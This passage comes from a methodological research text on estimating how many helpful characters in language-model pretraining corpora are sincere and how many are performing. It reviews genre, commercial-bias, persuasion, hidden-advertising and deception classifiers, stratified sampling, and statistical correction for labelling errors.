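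The small classifier matched the large model's format label 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time for the format with the lowest agreement. These tests covered only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. The percentages measure agreement with a model, so they can't be compared directly with the F1 scores above, which measure agreement with people. When the choices were reordered, the large model gave the same label as before 97% of the time.

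Several formats consist largely of people helping or claiming to help:

| Format | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% |
| Spam or advertisements | 2.2% |
| User review | 1.9% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% |

Comment sections, tutorials, question-and-answer forums, customer support and FAQs together make up 13.9% of the tokens. Product pages and spam make up 13.7%. These percentages measure the amount of text rather than the number of helpful characters, and a long product page may contain no helpful character.

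The product-page share is close to the 10.8% that HPLT v2 gives for informational persuasion, but the two schemes agree much less about blogs. Henriksson, Lundberg and Laippala (2025), in *Machine learning-based enrichment of social media*, labelled a million random English pages from HPLT v2 and found that about 11% were blogs or discussions. In WebOrganizer's corpus, personal blogs, comment sections and question-and-answer forums make up 32% of the tokens. Longer blog posts or broader definitions could explain part of the difference. WebOrganizer must also assign one format to every page. Estimates of the mix of helpers that rely on genre shares should use more than one scheme.

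Automatic clustering, which doesn't need anyone to define formats first, groups web pages more by topic than by format. Wettig and colleagues converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and sorted the pages into 24 clusters with similar embeddings. They then measured how well the clusters matched the topic and format labels, using a score that is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match. The clusters scored about 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for format, and using 576 clusters hardly changed either number. So automatic clustering would probably put the nurse and the mattress advertisement together, because both discuss back pain. If it can't separate a forum from a shop, it is even less likely to separate a sincere helper from a performed one.

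### Turning genre shares into bounds

Genre shares can still limit the possible proportion of performed helpers, if somebody is willing to say how common performers might be within each genre. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Estimate what share of all helper passages each genre contains.
2. Choose the lowest and highest plausible share of performed helpers within that genre.
3. Multiply each genre's share of passages by its lowest value and add the results to get the lower bound. Do the same with the highest values to get the upper bound.

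The percentages above are not enough for the first step, because a forum page may contain five helpers while an encyclopedia page contains none. Coders can count the helper passages in a sample of pages from each genre, and software can help find them. *Models for retrieving QA pairs from the web* (Eskelinen, 2023) describes a system in which one model, trained on register labels, finds pages likely to contain questions and answers, and a second model extracts the pairs.

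Suppose coders read 1,000 English pages with the same mix of registers as HPLT v2 and find 1,000 helper passages. The page counts below come from HPLT v2, and the other figures are invented.

| Register | Pages | Helper passages (invented) | Assumed performed share (invented) | Performed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive discussion | 65 | 260 | 5–30% | 13–78 |
| Narrative | 181 | 180 | 10–50% | 18–90 |
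| Informational persuasion | 108 | 110 | 70–100% | 77–110 |
| Informational description | 271 | 60 | 10–60% | 6–36 |
| Opinion | 54 | 50 | 10–60% | 5–30 |
| How-to or instructions | 18 | 40 | 10–50% | 4–20 |
| Several labels | 236 | 300 | 10–80% | 30–240 |
| Everything else | 67 | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | | 153–604 |

Performed helpers would make up between 15% and 60% of the total, so sincere helpers could outnumber them by more than five to one or be outnumbered by three to two.

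Even this wide range understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that few helpers are undetermined. If 55% of the helpers in discussions were undetermined, the highest value for that register would be 85% instead of 30%, and the overall upper bound would rise from 60% to 75%.

Errors in the genre labels matter less. Suppose the classifier mistook some sales pages for information pages, so that 50 of the 60 helper passages under informational description belonged under informational persuasion. Correcting this would change the bounds from 15% and 60% to 18% and 62%. A much better classifier would therefore barely narrow the range, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the motives within each genre.

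Genre labels affect the estimate only if the assumed ranges differ between genres. If every genre had a range of 10% to 60%, the overall range would also be 10% to 60%, however the pages were divided. In the example, the labels raise the lower bound only about five percentage points above 10%, mostly because we assume that at least 70% of the helpers on persuasive pages are performing. If an analyst can't defend that assumption, the classifier adds almost no information.

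The calculation is more useful for deciding which pages to code by hand. Pages with several labels account for nearly half the gap between the two totals (210 of 451 passages). If coders read a sample of those pages and narrowed the performed share to between 30% and 50%, the overall range would shrink to between 21% and 51%. The same work on instructions could reduce the gap by at most 16 passages.

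### What a genre label misses

Genre labels don't reliably show whether a writer is sincere or has something to sell. One page in Henriksson and colleagues' collection, labelled as informational persuasion, encourages readers to give up meat on Mondays and offers recipes and campaign materials. Its writers may sincerely care about their readers' health or about animals, but the label would be the same if they didn't. WebOrganizer puts guides to a website's own products under customer support, which separates out some of the writers with a commercial interest. But a hardware shop's general guide to hanging a door would still be a tutorial, even if the shop published it only to sell drills. Detecting that kind of interest requires a classifier trained on commercial intent.

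A single page can also contain helpers with different motives. In a forum thread, a volunteer might spend an hour diagnosing a stranger's boiler while another user recommends a repair company he owns. Both get the page's genre label. Giving the page several labels doesn't solve this, because the labels don't show which helper belongs to which genre.

The CORE-based classifier receives only the first 512 tokens of a page, while the median English page in its training collection has about 800. It would miss a helper who appears near the end, or a closing paragraph that turns friendly advice into a sales pitch. Wettig and colleagues' classifier accepts up to 8,192 tokens but assigns each page only one format.

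Fictional helpers are the hardest to find because the CORE-based scheme puts stories in the narrative register, which consists largely of news reports and blogs. A short story about a nurse therefore gets the same label as a newspaper's account of a rescue. This is a serious limitation, because fiction often provides the clearest evidence of a character's motive.

WebOrganizer has a creative-writing format that accounts for 1.9% of its tokens, but the category combines stories and chapters of novels with poems and song lyrics. The figure also covers only web pages, and a corpus with many novels could contain far more fictional helpers than it suggests.

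## Classifiers for commercial, persuasive and deceptive intent

Some classifiers score a text for commercial influence, persuasive technique or deception. They come closer to measuring motive than genre labels do, since a genre label can't show whether a tutorial's publisher has something to sell. But nobody built these classifiers to distinguish sincere helpers from those who are performing.

In an invented web page called "Choosing a first hearing aid for your mum", the writer, Ruth, describes how her mother gave up on phone calls. Ruth compares three hearing aids and admits that her favourite has a fiddly battery door, though her mother "got the hang of it in a week". She advises readers to book a hearing test before buying anything, and ends with a link to "the one we chose".

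Ruth's mother does have hearing loss, but she wears a different model. Ruth earns 8% on every sale through the link, so she recommends the most expensive of the three, and she would delete the page if the payments stopped. She is therefore a performed helper. Nothing in the page's text reveals this, so a coder following the codebook would label her undetermined.

### A scale for commercial influence

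Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, present a family of small language models that label documents on 18 properties, such as writing quality, intended audience and business sector. The property closest to motive is commercial bias, meaning how far commercial interests affect a text's objectivity and its value as information. It has five steps:

| Step | What the text does | Example |
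|---|---|---|
| None | Informs, with no promotional language | Academic paper |
| Minimal | Mentions products but stays balanced | Balanced product review |
| Moderate | Mixes useful information with promotion | Useful company blog |
| Heavy | Mostly promotes, with some information | Marketing article disguised as information |
| Pure marketing | Only promotes | Sales page |

The main indicators are the tone, whether the text is meant to inform or to sell, whether it mentions alternatives and drawbacks, and how overt the sales pitch is. Ruth's page would probably get "minimal", because it compares products, mentions a fault and doesn't pressure anyone to buy. The same words would get the same label if a daughter with no commission had written them.

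The scale also covers only commercial motives. A page from a novel in which a nephew nurses his aunt for her inheritance would probably get "none". A page that advertises a physiotherapist's clinic might get "heavy" even if she cares about her patients. Like a genre label, the score applies to a whole page, even if the page shows several people helping.

To train these models, Idahl and colleagues had several leading language models label a varied sample of documents using a manual of about 8,000 words, then used the labels as training data. Wettig and colleagues also used this method, called distillation, for topics and formats. The largest of the three resulting models has 4 billion parameters and labels about 27 documents per second on one GPU. Idahl and colleagues have released its labels for more than three billion documents. Apart from PDFs, encyclopedia articles and synthetic text,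 the English documents all come from the high-quality part of the Nemotron-CC corpus, so the release can't show how commercial the unfiltered English web is. Even that part contains some heavy marketing.

On 3,000 test documents, the 4-billion-parameter model had an overall agreement score of 0.779 with Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger Google model. This score averages 17 properties with equal weight. Idahl and colleagues show the score for commercial bias only in charts, and the overall score is a poor guide to it. If the other 16 properties averaged about 0.80, commercial bias could score 0.50 and the overall score would still be 0.779.

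For properties with ordered steps, the measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. On a five-step scale, confusing "none" with "pure marketing" carries 16 times the penalty of confusing "none" with "minimal". This weighting makes sense for removing advertisements from a corpus. It is less suitable for counting helpers, because skilled performers like Ruth probably score near "none", and confusing "none" with "minimal" carries the smallest penalty.

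The reference labels also come from a model, and Idahl and colleagues did not compare them with labels from people. They acknowledge that their models and the reference model may share biases, which high agreement would hide. If Gemini wrongly judges Ruth to be a devoted daughter, a small model that makes the same mistake counts as correct.

### Scoring persuasion

People can perform helpfulness without selling anything, so a researcher might look for persuasive techniques instead of commercial intent. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides these techniques into 15 dimensions under Aristotle's appeals to reason, character and emotion. For example, evidence falls under reason, politeness under character and urgency under emotion. The accompanying software splits the dimensions into 55 smaller features and detects them mainly with word lists and simple rules, so a researcher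 can trace each score to particular words.

Most features get a score between 0 and 1 from a formula in which *r* is the number of matches per 100 tokens:

score = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*)

If a 400-token page contains eight phrases such as "only today", *r* is 2 and the score is about 0.63. Sixteen would raise it only to about 0.86, because each extra match adds less. The score for a dimension is the average of its feature scores.

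Gong and colleagues checked the index by showing people pairs of texts, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, without the scores. In 86.2% of 289 comparisons, people picked the high-scoring text as the one that used more of the technique. The index seems to measure roughly what it should, although Gong and colleagues note that word lists handle irony and sarcasm poorly.

But persuasive technique is poor evidence of motive. Ruth's page would score low on urgency but might score higher on addressing objections, since she mentions the battery door as a problem and then dismisses it. Gong and colleagues cite research showing that messages that raise and refute an objection persuade better than one-sided ones. The admission that makes Ruth look balanced on the commercial-bias scale may therefore also help her sell.

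A nurse who writes "Call an ambulance now, don't wait until morning" because she is worried about the patient would score high on urgency. A researcher who treated a high score as a sign of performance would classify her as a performer and fail to flag Ruth.

Careful annotators can agree fairly well about manipulative techniques. For *When Agents Persuade* (2026), one annotator labelled 500 articles as propaganda or not, and two others each labelled half of them. Cohen's kappa between the first annotator and the other two was 0.62 and 0.60. It rose to 0.87 and 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again, though some of the improvement may come from remembering the discussion. The initial figures are still well above the alpha of about 0.30 that Rashkin and colleagues reported for motives. The tasks and measures differ, but people may find techniques easier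 to identify than motives.

### Finding hidden advertisements

Detectors of undisclosed advertising look for signs of payment. The simplest detectors use rules to search for coupon codes or tags such as "#ad". *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) notes that these rules are precise when the cues are explicit but perform poorly when a disclosure is implicit or unusual.

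Many advertisements have no disclosure. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a finding that only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest has one. Affiliate content earns its creator a commission on sales, as Ruth's page does. The paper also cites an estimate that 17.7% of influencer posts that declare no sponsorship are sponsored. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) gives the same percentage as a share of all posts, so it is safest to treat the figure as a rough guide.

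The Instagram study also shows how to train a detector without knowing every writer's motive. The researchers used openly sponsored posts as examples of advertising and all other posts as negative examples. They then tested it on a sample that included undisclosed advertisements they had identified by hand. However, some of the negative examples are hidden advertisements, which could teach the detector to overlook similar posts. Deleting the disclosures from the training text is also important, because otherwise the detector may learn little more than to search for "#ad".

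Some detectors use evidence that a pretraining corpus doesn't contain. *Computational Studies in Influencer Marketing* (2025), a review of the field, describes one that combines a post's language with its images and information about the surrounding community. On Ruth's page, the best clue is probably a referral code in the link's address. Text-extraction software often discards link addresses, so an auditor would need to return to the original page to find the code.

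Language models can assess more than explicit cues, but they also struggle with hidden advertising. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* describes a 2025 study by Gui and colleagues, who asked language models to decide whether posts were advertisements and to justify each decision under advertising law. The models did much worse on ambiguous posts, and they misidentified the most cues when the advertising was hidden.

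### Detecting lies

People are poor at recognising lies unaided. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Early work on fake reviews suggested that software could detect them far better than people. In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott and colleagues (2011) collected 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, invent 400 favourable reviews of the same hotels. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) reports that a classifier trained on words and short phrases from these reviews was nearly 90% accurate. *Deception detection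 in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that people were only 57% accurate on the positive reviews and 61% on a later set of negative ones.

The truthful and fake reviews also came from different groups of writers, so a classifier could score well by recognising how Mechanical Turk workers write, even if it learned nothing about lying. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, warn that this difference may inflate the results. About a quarter of the 289 reports they covered used these hotel reviews.

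Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 classifiers when truths and lies are equally common. Testing a classifier on a different dataset lowered its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average. Some of the studies they cite found much larger losses, with accuracy falling to chance when a classifier trained on deceptive opinions was tested on deceptive intentions. This is worrying for an audit of helpers, because a classifier trained on fake reviews learns from false opinions and may miss a con artist whose kindness hides an intention.

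The average may be too high. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that the researchers could check. In many others, the researchers told participants to lie or tell the truth and had little control over what they wrote. Reported accuracy was 5.7 points higher in studies of this kind than in those with checkable statements.

Classifiers also have trouble when lies are rare. If 90% of the statements are truthful, calling all of them truthful gives 90% accuracy, but Loconte and colleagues estimate that the average classifier is only 83.6% accurate. An auditor should therefore report how many performers a classifier detects, as well as its overall accuracy.

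In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) tried to separate lying from being wrong. They asked people to write persuasive arguments for claims (for example, that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion) and to report their beliefs. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe it, whether or not the claim was true. They later revised the procedure to record beliefs before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change a person's mind.

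Several types of classifier, including some that did well on older datasets, performed close to chance on these arguments. Large language models given simple instructions, including the larger ones, called most of the arguments truthful. Their explanations show that they often treated correct facts and personal opinions as signs of honesty, and Ruth's page contains plenty of both. When asked to reason step by step, the models were instead biased toward calling arguments deceptive.

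Text may reveal some lies despite these results. The participants had little at stake, which Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge may have weakened any clues. Loconte and colleagues still favour classifiers over unaided human judgement, which is less accurate. Their literature searches ended in March 2025, so their review doesn't cover the language models available in late 2026. Newer models may do better, but they would need testing on lies from sources their developers hadn't used for training.

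Even a perfect lie detector would not measure sincerity. It would flag Ruth's claim about "the one we chose", but she could delete that sentence and still earn the commission. A sincere friend might also lie, for instance by telling a nervous speaker that nobody noticed their mistake.

### Why skilled performers look sincere

All these tools rely on performers leaving marks, such as pushy language or a coupon code, so an analyst who counts every unflagged helper as sincere will include skilled performers by mistake. Human coders may share this weakness. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A competent performer is therefore less likely to arouse suspicion.

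Suppose a corpus has 1,000 helper passages, 700 sincere and 300 performed, and that half the performers are skilled. A classifier flags 90% of the clumsy performers, 10% of the skilled ones and 5% of the sincere helpers:

| Helpers | Passages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Clumsy performers | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Skilled performers | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 815 |

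The analyst would report that 81.5% of helpers are sincere, when the true figure is 70%. If all 300 performers were skilled, the reported figure would rise to 93.5%. So better performances make the corpus look more sincere, even though the true share of sincere helpers is still 70%.

The estimate of the sincere share can also be too low if performers are rare. With 960 sincere helpers and 40 performers, half of them skilled, the same classifier would wrongly flag 48 sincere helpers and miss 20 performers. The analyst would report 93.2% sincere instead of 96%. The estimate is too high whenever the missed performers outnumber the wrongly flagged sincere helpers. Corpus audits can correct for both kinds of error if researchers know how often each occurs.

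The analyst can avoid this false precision by labelling unflagged helpers "undetermined" until someone finds evidence that they care about the person they are helping. In the example, the analyst would report 185 probable performers and 815 helpers whose motives are still unknown instead of a single percentage, which matches what the classifier found.

Even when a page shows no sign that its helpful character is performing, the performance can affect a language model, which may pick up cues from elsewhere in the corpus. For example, Ruth might boast on a marketing forum about her commissions, and a classifier that reads one page at a time couldn't connect that post to her hearing-aid guide.

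### Using text with a known motive

Researchers can estimate how many performers a classifier misses by testing it on helpers whose motives they already know. They would remove the sentences that reveal the motive, run the classifier on what remains and count how many of the performers it fails to flag. Three kinds of text are especially useful:

| Text | Evidence of motive | What to remove | Main weakness |
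|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed sponsorship | The writer declares the payment | The disclosure and any coupon code | People who disclose may try less hard to conceal |
| Letters and call scripts from fraud convictions | Court findings | Later comments that identify the fraud | Fraudsters whom nobody caught may write differently |
| Stories of deceit | The narrator reveals the deception | Everything from the reveal onward | Authors often plant clues for readers |

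Disclosed sponsorship is plentiful, but payment alone doesn't establish motive. Coders should keep only cases where the text gives evidence that the payment explains the help, or treat the result as a test for paid help alone. Fraud convictions supply performers who fooled at least some of their victims. However, a verdict doesn't show that every statement the person made was dishonest, and Loconte and colleagues classify labels drawn from judges' decisions as inferred. Stories can provide the most skilled performers, since an author can make a con artist as convincing as the plot requires. Researchers should use unpublished or very recent stories, because a language model may have learned the ending of a famous novel in training.

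The estimated number of performing helpers could vary widely with the kind of text researchers use to measure a classifier's miss rate. Suppose a classifier flags 150 of 1,000 helper passages and never flags a sincere helper. If it misses 30% of disclosed sponsors, 60% of convicted fraudsters and 80% of fictional con artists (invented figures), the corpus might contain about 214, 375 or 750 performed passages, depending on which miss rate applies. Researchers should therefore report the miss rate for each kind of text, since a single average would depend mostly on how many examples of each they collected.

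The test also needs sincere helpers, to show how often the classifier flags them by mistake, and they should come from sources similar to those of the performing helpers. Comparing sponsored blog posts with devoted nurses in novels would repeat the problem with the hotel reviews, because the classifier could succeed by distinguishing blogs from novels. A fairer test would use stories by the same author, including some in which a kind stranger turns out to be a thief and others in which the stranger really is kind. Each story would be cut off before the reader finds out which.

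## Corpus audits that sample helper passages and estimate a share

A corpus audit estimates what a huge collection of text contains by examining a random sample. The auditors label the sample, measure how often the labels are wrong and adjust the estimate to correct for those errors. They can therefore use a classifier that misses many characters who are performing, as long as they know roughly how many it misses.

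The closest published example to an audit of helpers is about politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew 500,000 random documents from Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models, skipping the parts containing code and mathematics. Removing documents that weren't in English left 473,837. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The models classed 3.84% as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning, so left-leaning documents seemed 1.77 times as common.

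An audit of helpers could follow similar steps:

1. Choose a corpus whose full text is available.
2. Find the documents most likely to contain helper passages.
3. Draw a random sample that also includes less likely documents.
4. Identify each helper and label the motive using the codebook.
5. Correct the result for labelling errors.
6. Report an interval and say whether it describes documents, passages or tokens.

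### Choosing a corpus

FineWeb contains more than 18.5 trillion tokens of cleaned English web pages, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). The Common Pile collects openly licensed and public-domain text, including old books, so it is a better place to look for helpers in novels.

Dolma 3 has the advantage that researchers can also study the models trained on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs. The rest is mostly code and mathematics. The mix has no separate collection of novels, so most of its fictional helpers must come from stories on the web.

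The downloadable version may differ slightly from what the models read, because the developers reconstructed it after training. *SwaFlow* (2026), which trains other models on Dolma 3, notes that some repeated text in the web portion is marked for removal, with no instructions for removing it. The marked text appears in 14.3% of the documents but makes up only 1.63% of the text. That is probably too little to change an estimate much, but auditors should say which version they used.

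Auditors should also audit each stage of training separately. After pretraining, the Olmo 3 developers trained their models on another 100 billion tokens, 5.9% of which are multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from Reddit posts and comments. A volunteer's patient explanation could become a question with four possible answers, which would remove the helper and any evidence of their motive.

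### What the search tools can count

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a platform with two functions and applied it to ten corpora. The count function tallies properties such as document length, website and duplicate text across an entire corpus. The search function counts the documents that contain a word, a phrase or a combination of terms, such as those with "nurse" and "stayed" but without "salary". An auditor could use it to count the documents that contain "happy to help", but not to determine how many of their writers were sincere.

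*Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine for exact phrases that covers 5 trillion tokens across four corpora. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows. The positions where "let me help you" begins therefore form one block in the list, and the length of that block is the count. A search of RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine can also retrieve the documents, so a coder can read what surrounds the phrase. A related tool, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), offers exact search of newer web text, including a Common Crawl collection from 2025.

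*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's response rather than from a sample of the corpus. It finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the model's training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds.

A researcher could use OLMoTrace to see whether an assistant's comforting phrase also appears in a nurse's memoir or a call-centre script. But it returns at most ten documents, so it is unsuitable for estimating how common either source is. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document may not have caused the response.

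Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool worked well on 7-token excerpts but was ineffective on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupted the match. The same problem would probably arise if a model paraphrased familiar advice.

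### Why keyword searches find talk about helping

People who are helping someone rarely say so. A search for "help", "care" or "support" would miss a neighbour who writes, "Mine did that last winter. Turn the valve a quarter turn and wait ten minutes." It would more easily find mission statements, thank-you notes, articles about kindness, and a company's page about its "caring support team", even though that page may not help anyone.

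*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) uses phrase counts to trace where language models learned to talk about themselves. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens collected before chatbot transcripts were common. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a version of Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used for post-training. Phrases such as "the chatbot said" occur 1,415 times in Dolma. Šekrst concludes that the pretraining text depicts machines speaking, while the post-training text contains a machine's own speech. An auditor who searched for "chatbot" would mostly find depictions of machines speaking.

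Searching by keyword can also distort the estimated share of sincere helpers. Suppose 80% of the helpers in a corpus are sincere and 20% are performing, and that "here to help" appears in 2% of the sincere passages and 20% of the performed ones. Out of 1,000 passages, the search would find 16 sincere helpers and 40 performers, which would put the estimated share of performers at 71%. Searching a larger corpus would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

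Keywords are still useful for finding documents to read first. A classifier trained on passages that coders have already identified would find more of the helpers who never mention helping. Either way, the audit must also sample documents that the search didn't select.

### Drawing the sample

In a stratified sample, auditors divide the corpus into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. They can then read more documents from the strata where helpers are common, and weight the results so that each stratum counts in proportion to its true size.

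Suppose a detector gives each document a high, medium or low score for how likely it is to contain a helper. Coders read 1,000 random documents from each group:

| Detector score | Share of all documents | Helper passages found | Performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 1,200 | 180 |
| Medium | 15% | 200 | 50 |
| Low | 80% | 10 | 5 |

Multiplying each row by its share of all documents gives 20.5 performed passages out of 98, or 21%. Adding up the columns without this weighting gives 235 out of 1,410, or 17%, which is misleading because the high-scoring documents were one third of the sample but are only 5% of the corpus.

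The low-scoring documents contribute about 8% of all helpers, even though only about one in a hundred contains any. They also add much of the uncertainty in the overall estimate. If 8 of the 10 helpers found in them had been performing instead of 5, that estimate would be 23%, and if only 2 had been, it would be 18%. The coders should therefore read more low-scoring documents.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies a similar idea to online platforms. A model guides the random sampling toward likely violations, a language model labels the sample, and the system produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. Such a method works only if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Performers in documents that can never be sampled don't affect the estimate.

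Topic and format labels can also define the strata. Dolma 3 already divides its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, which gives 480 groups. Its developers didn't label formats, so an auditor who wants to separate forums from product pages would have to run Wettig and colleagues' format classifier.

### Finding the helper in fiction, forums and transcripts

Before coders can judge a motive, they need to know whose it is. This is hardest in fiction, where one character may appear as "Anna", "the nurse" and "she". BookNLP, a program for analysing novels, finds the mentions of people, groups those that refer to the same character, and links each quotation to its speaker. A large language model can do the same if given a chapter and asked for a list of characters and the speaker of each line.

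The auditor can then gather the narration about that character from the rest of the book. The nephew from the earlier example might tell his aunt, "You mustn't worry about the bills," and his motive might appear only forty pages later, when the narrator says that "he" had already valued the house. If the program links that "he" to the doctor, the audit misses this evidence against the nephew and wrongly counts the doctor as a performer.

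These errors accumulate. If a program finds 90% of helper passages, names the right helper in 85% of those, and labels the motive correctly in 80% of those, it handles 61% of all helper passages correctly, assuming the three success rates are independent. Accuracy on one novel may not predict accuracy on another, because lines followed by "said Anna" are much easier to attribute than a rapid exchange between three people. Auditors should therefore measure each rate on their own material.

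Researchers can already extract records of characters' behaviour from many books. *ACTOR* (2026), which trains models to play literary characters, uses such records from 143 works, including more than 270,000 for training. The records are meant for predicting what a character will do next, so they don't include labels for motive.

Usernames make it much easier to identify speakers in forums. *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026) builds a collection of 11,066 support conversations from large Reddit communities such as r/mentalhealth, but the researchers discarded some conversations because of their length, topic or number of upvotes. This filtering makes sense for training a simulator, but an audit that did the same would estimate the motives of popular helpers. Auditors also need to check that the corpus kept the usernames, since without them two people may look like one person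 who changed their mind.

Transcripts usually mark who is speaking, and researchers have coded many of them. *AROMA* (2026) analyses the roles that supporters play in 99,872 segments from 7,515 conversations. But a supporter's role doesn't establish their motive, and some of the conversations are between two AI systems.

In ESConv, one of its 13 sources, the conversations look like one ordinary person comforting another, with small talk and personal stories. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) explains that the supporters were crowdworkers trained to explore the problem, offer comfort and then suggest action. The transcripts can leave this out, so a coder who reads only them should usually choose "undetermined". Knowing about the training doesn't settle whether the supporters were sincere either, and the auditor should keep labels that use such outside information separate from those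 based on the text.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Suppose a machine labels a large sample of helper passages and flags those it considers performed. Its sensitivity is the share of performed passages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of all other passages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged passages then come from two sources:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

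The first part counts performers whom the machine caught, and the second counts other helpers whom it flagged by mistake. Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share produces the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its two authors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

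true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the machine flags 20% of passages, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, the true share is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%. To check this, suppose 167 of 1,000 passages are performed. The machine correctly flags 117 of them and wrongly flags 83 of the other 833, for a total of 200.

If the sensitivity is 0.6 and the specificity is 0.8, the corrected share is 0 ÷ 0.40, or zero. A machine with that specificity would flag 200 out of 1,000 passages even if nobody was performing, so the flags are no evidence of performers. The same 20% flag rate can therefore give a corrected share of one in six or zero, depending on the machine's sensitivity and specificity.

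If the flagged share were lower still, the formula would give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has this problem when it estimates how often peer reviewers make similar comments. Its classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it should flag about 3.2% of pairs even if none are similar. When it flags fewer than that, the paper reports an estimate of zero.

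Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Auditors usually get them from a small calibration set labelled by both people and the machine. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for an interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the values of 0.7 and 0.9 come from 100 performed passages and 100 others, the formula gives an interval of about 6% to 24%, even if the machine has labelled billions of passages.

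Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most helpers in the example aren't performing. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot with about ten passages of each kind to decide where more labels would help most. Here, 150 non-performed passages and 50 performed ones would narrow the interval by a little over a tenth. Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That example makes the method look more precise than it usually would be, because the corrected share is exactly zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

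The correction becomes unreliable when the machine labeller is barely better than guessing. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so halving J roughly doubles the width of the interval.

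*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that found only about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with automated agents. On one set of conversations the judge reported no defects, and a count of zero can't be corrected to estimate the true rate. Where it did report defects, the paper estimates that a reported rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%.

When a category is rare, most of the passages a classifier flags can be false positives. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* checked 975 documents from Dolma 3 that a classifier had called severely harmful, and confirmed only 2.7% of them. Many of the others were source code, safety data sheets or website ownership records. An audit that counts con artists separately could have the same problem. If one passage in 1,000 contains a con artist, a classifier with 99% specificity would produce about ten false positives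 for every passage that contains one.

Error rates can also differ between the groups an auditor wants to compare. Ceron and colleagues report a ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of 1.77, with an interval of 1.73 to 1.82 that reflects only sampling error. Their labeller found 81% of left-leaning documents and 89% of right-leaning ones in a hand-labelled sample from Dolma, and 59% and 75% in a set of news articles. Correcting only for the missed documents would raise the ratio to about 1.95 using the Dolma rates or 2.25 using the news rates, both far outside the published interval. False positives could also change the ratio, especially since about 94% of the documents were labelled neutral.

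### Whether error rates carry over

Lee and colleagues show that auditors can measure sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them if the machine's chance of error depends only on the true label. The proportion of performers can then differ between the calibration set and the corpus without biasing the corrected estimate.

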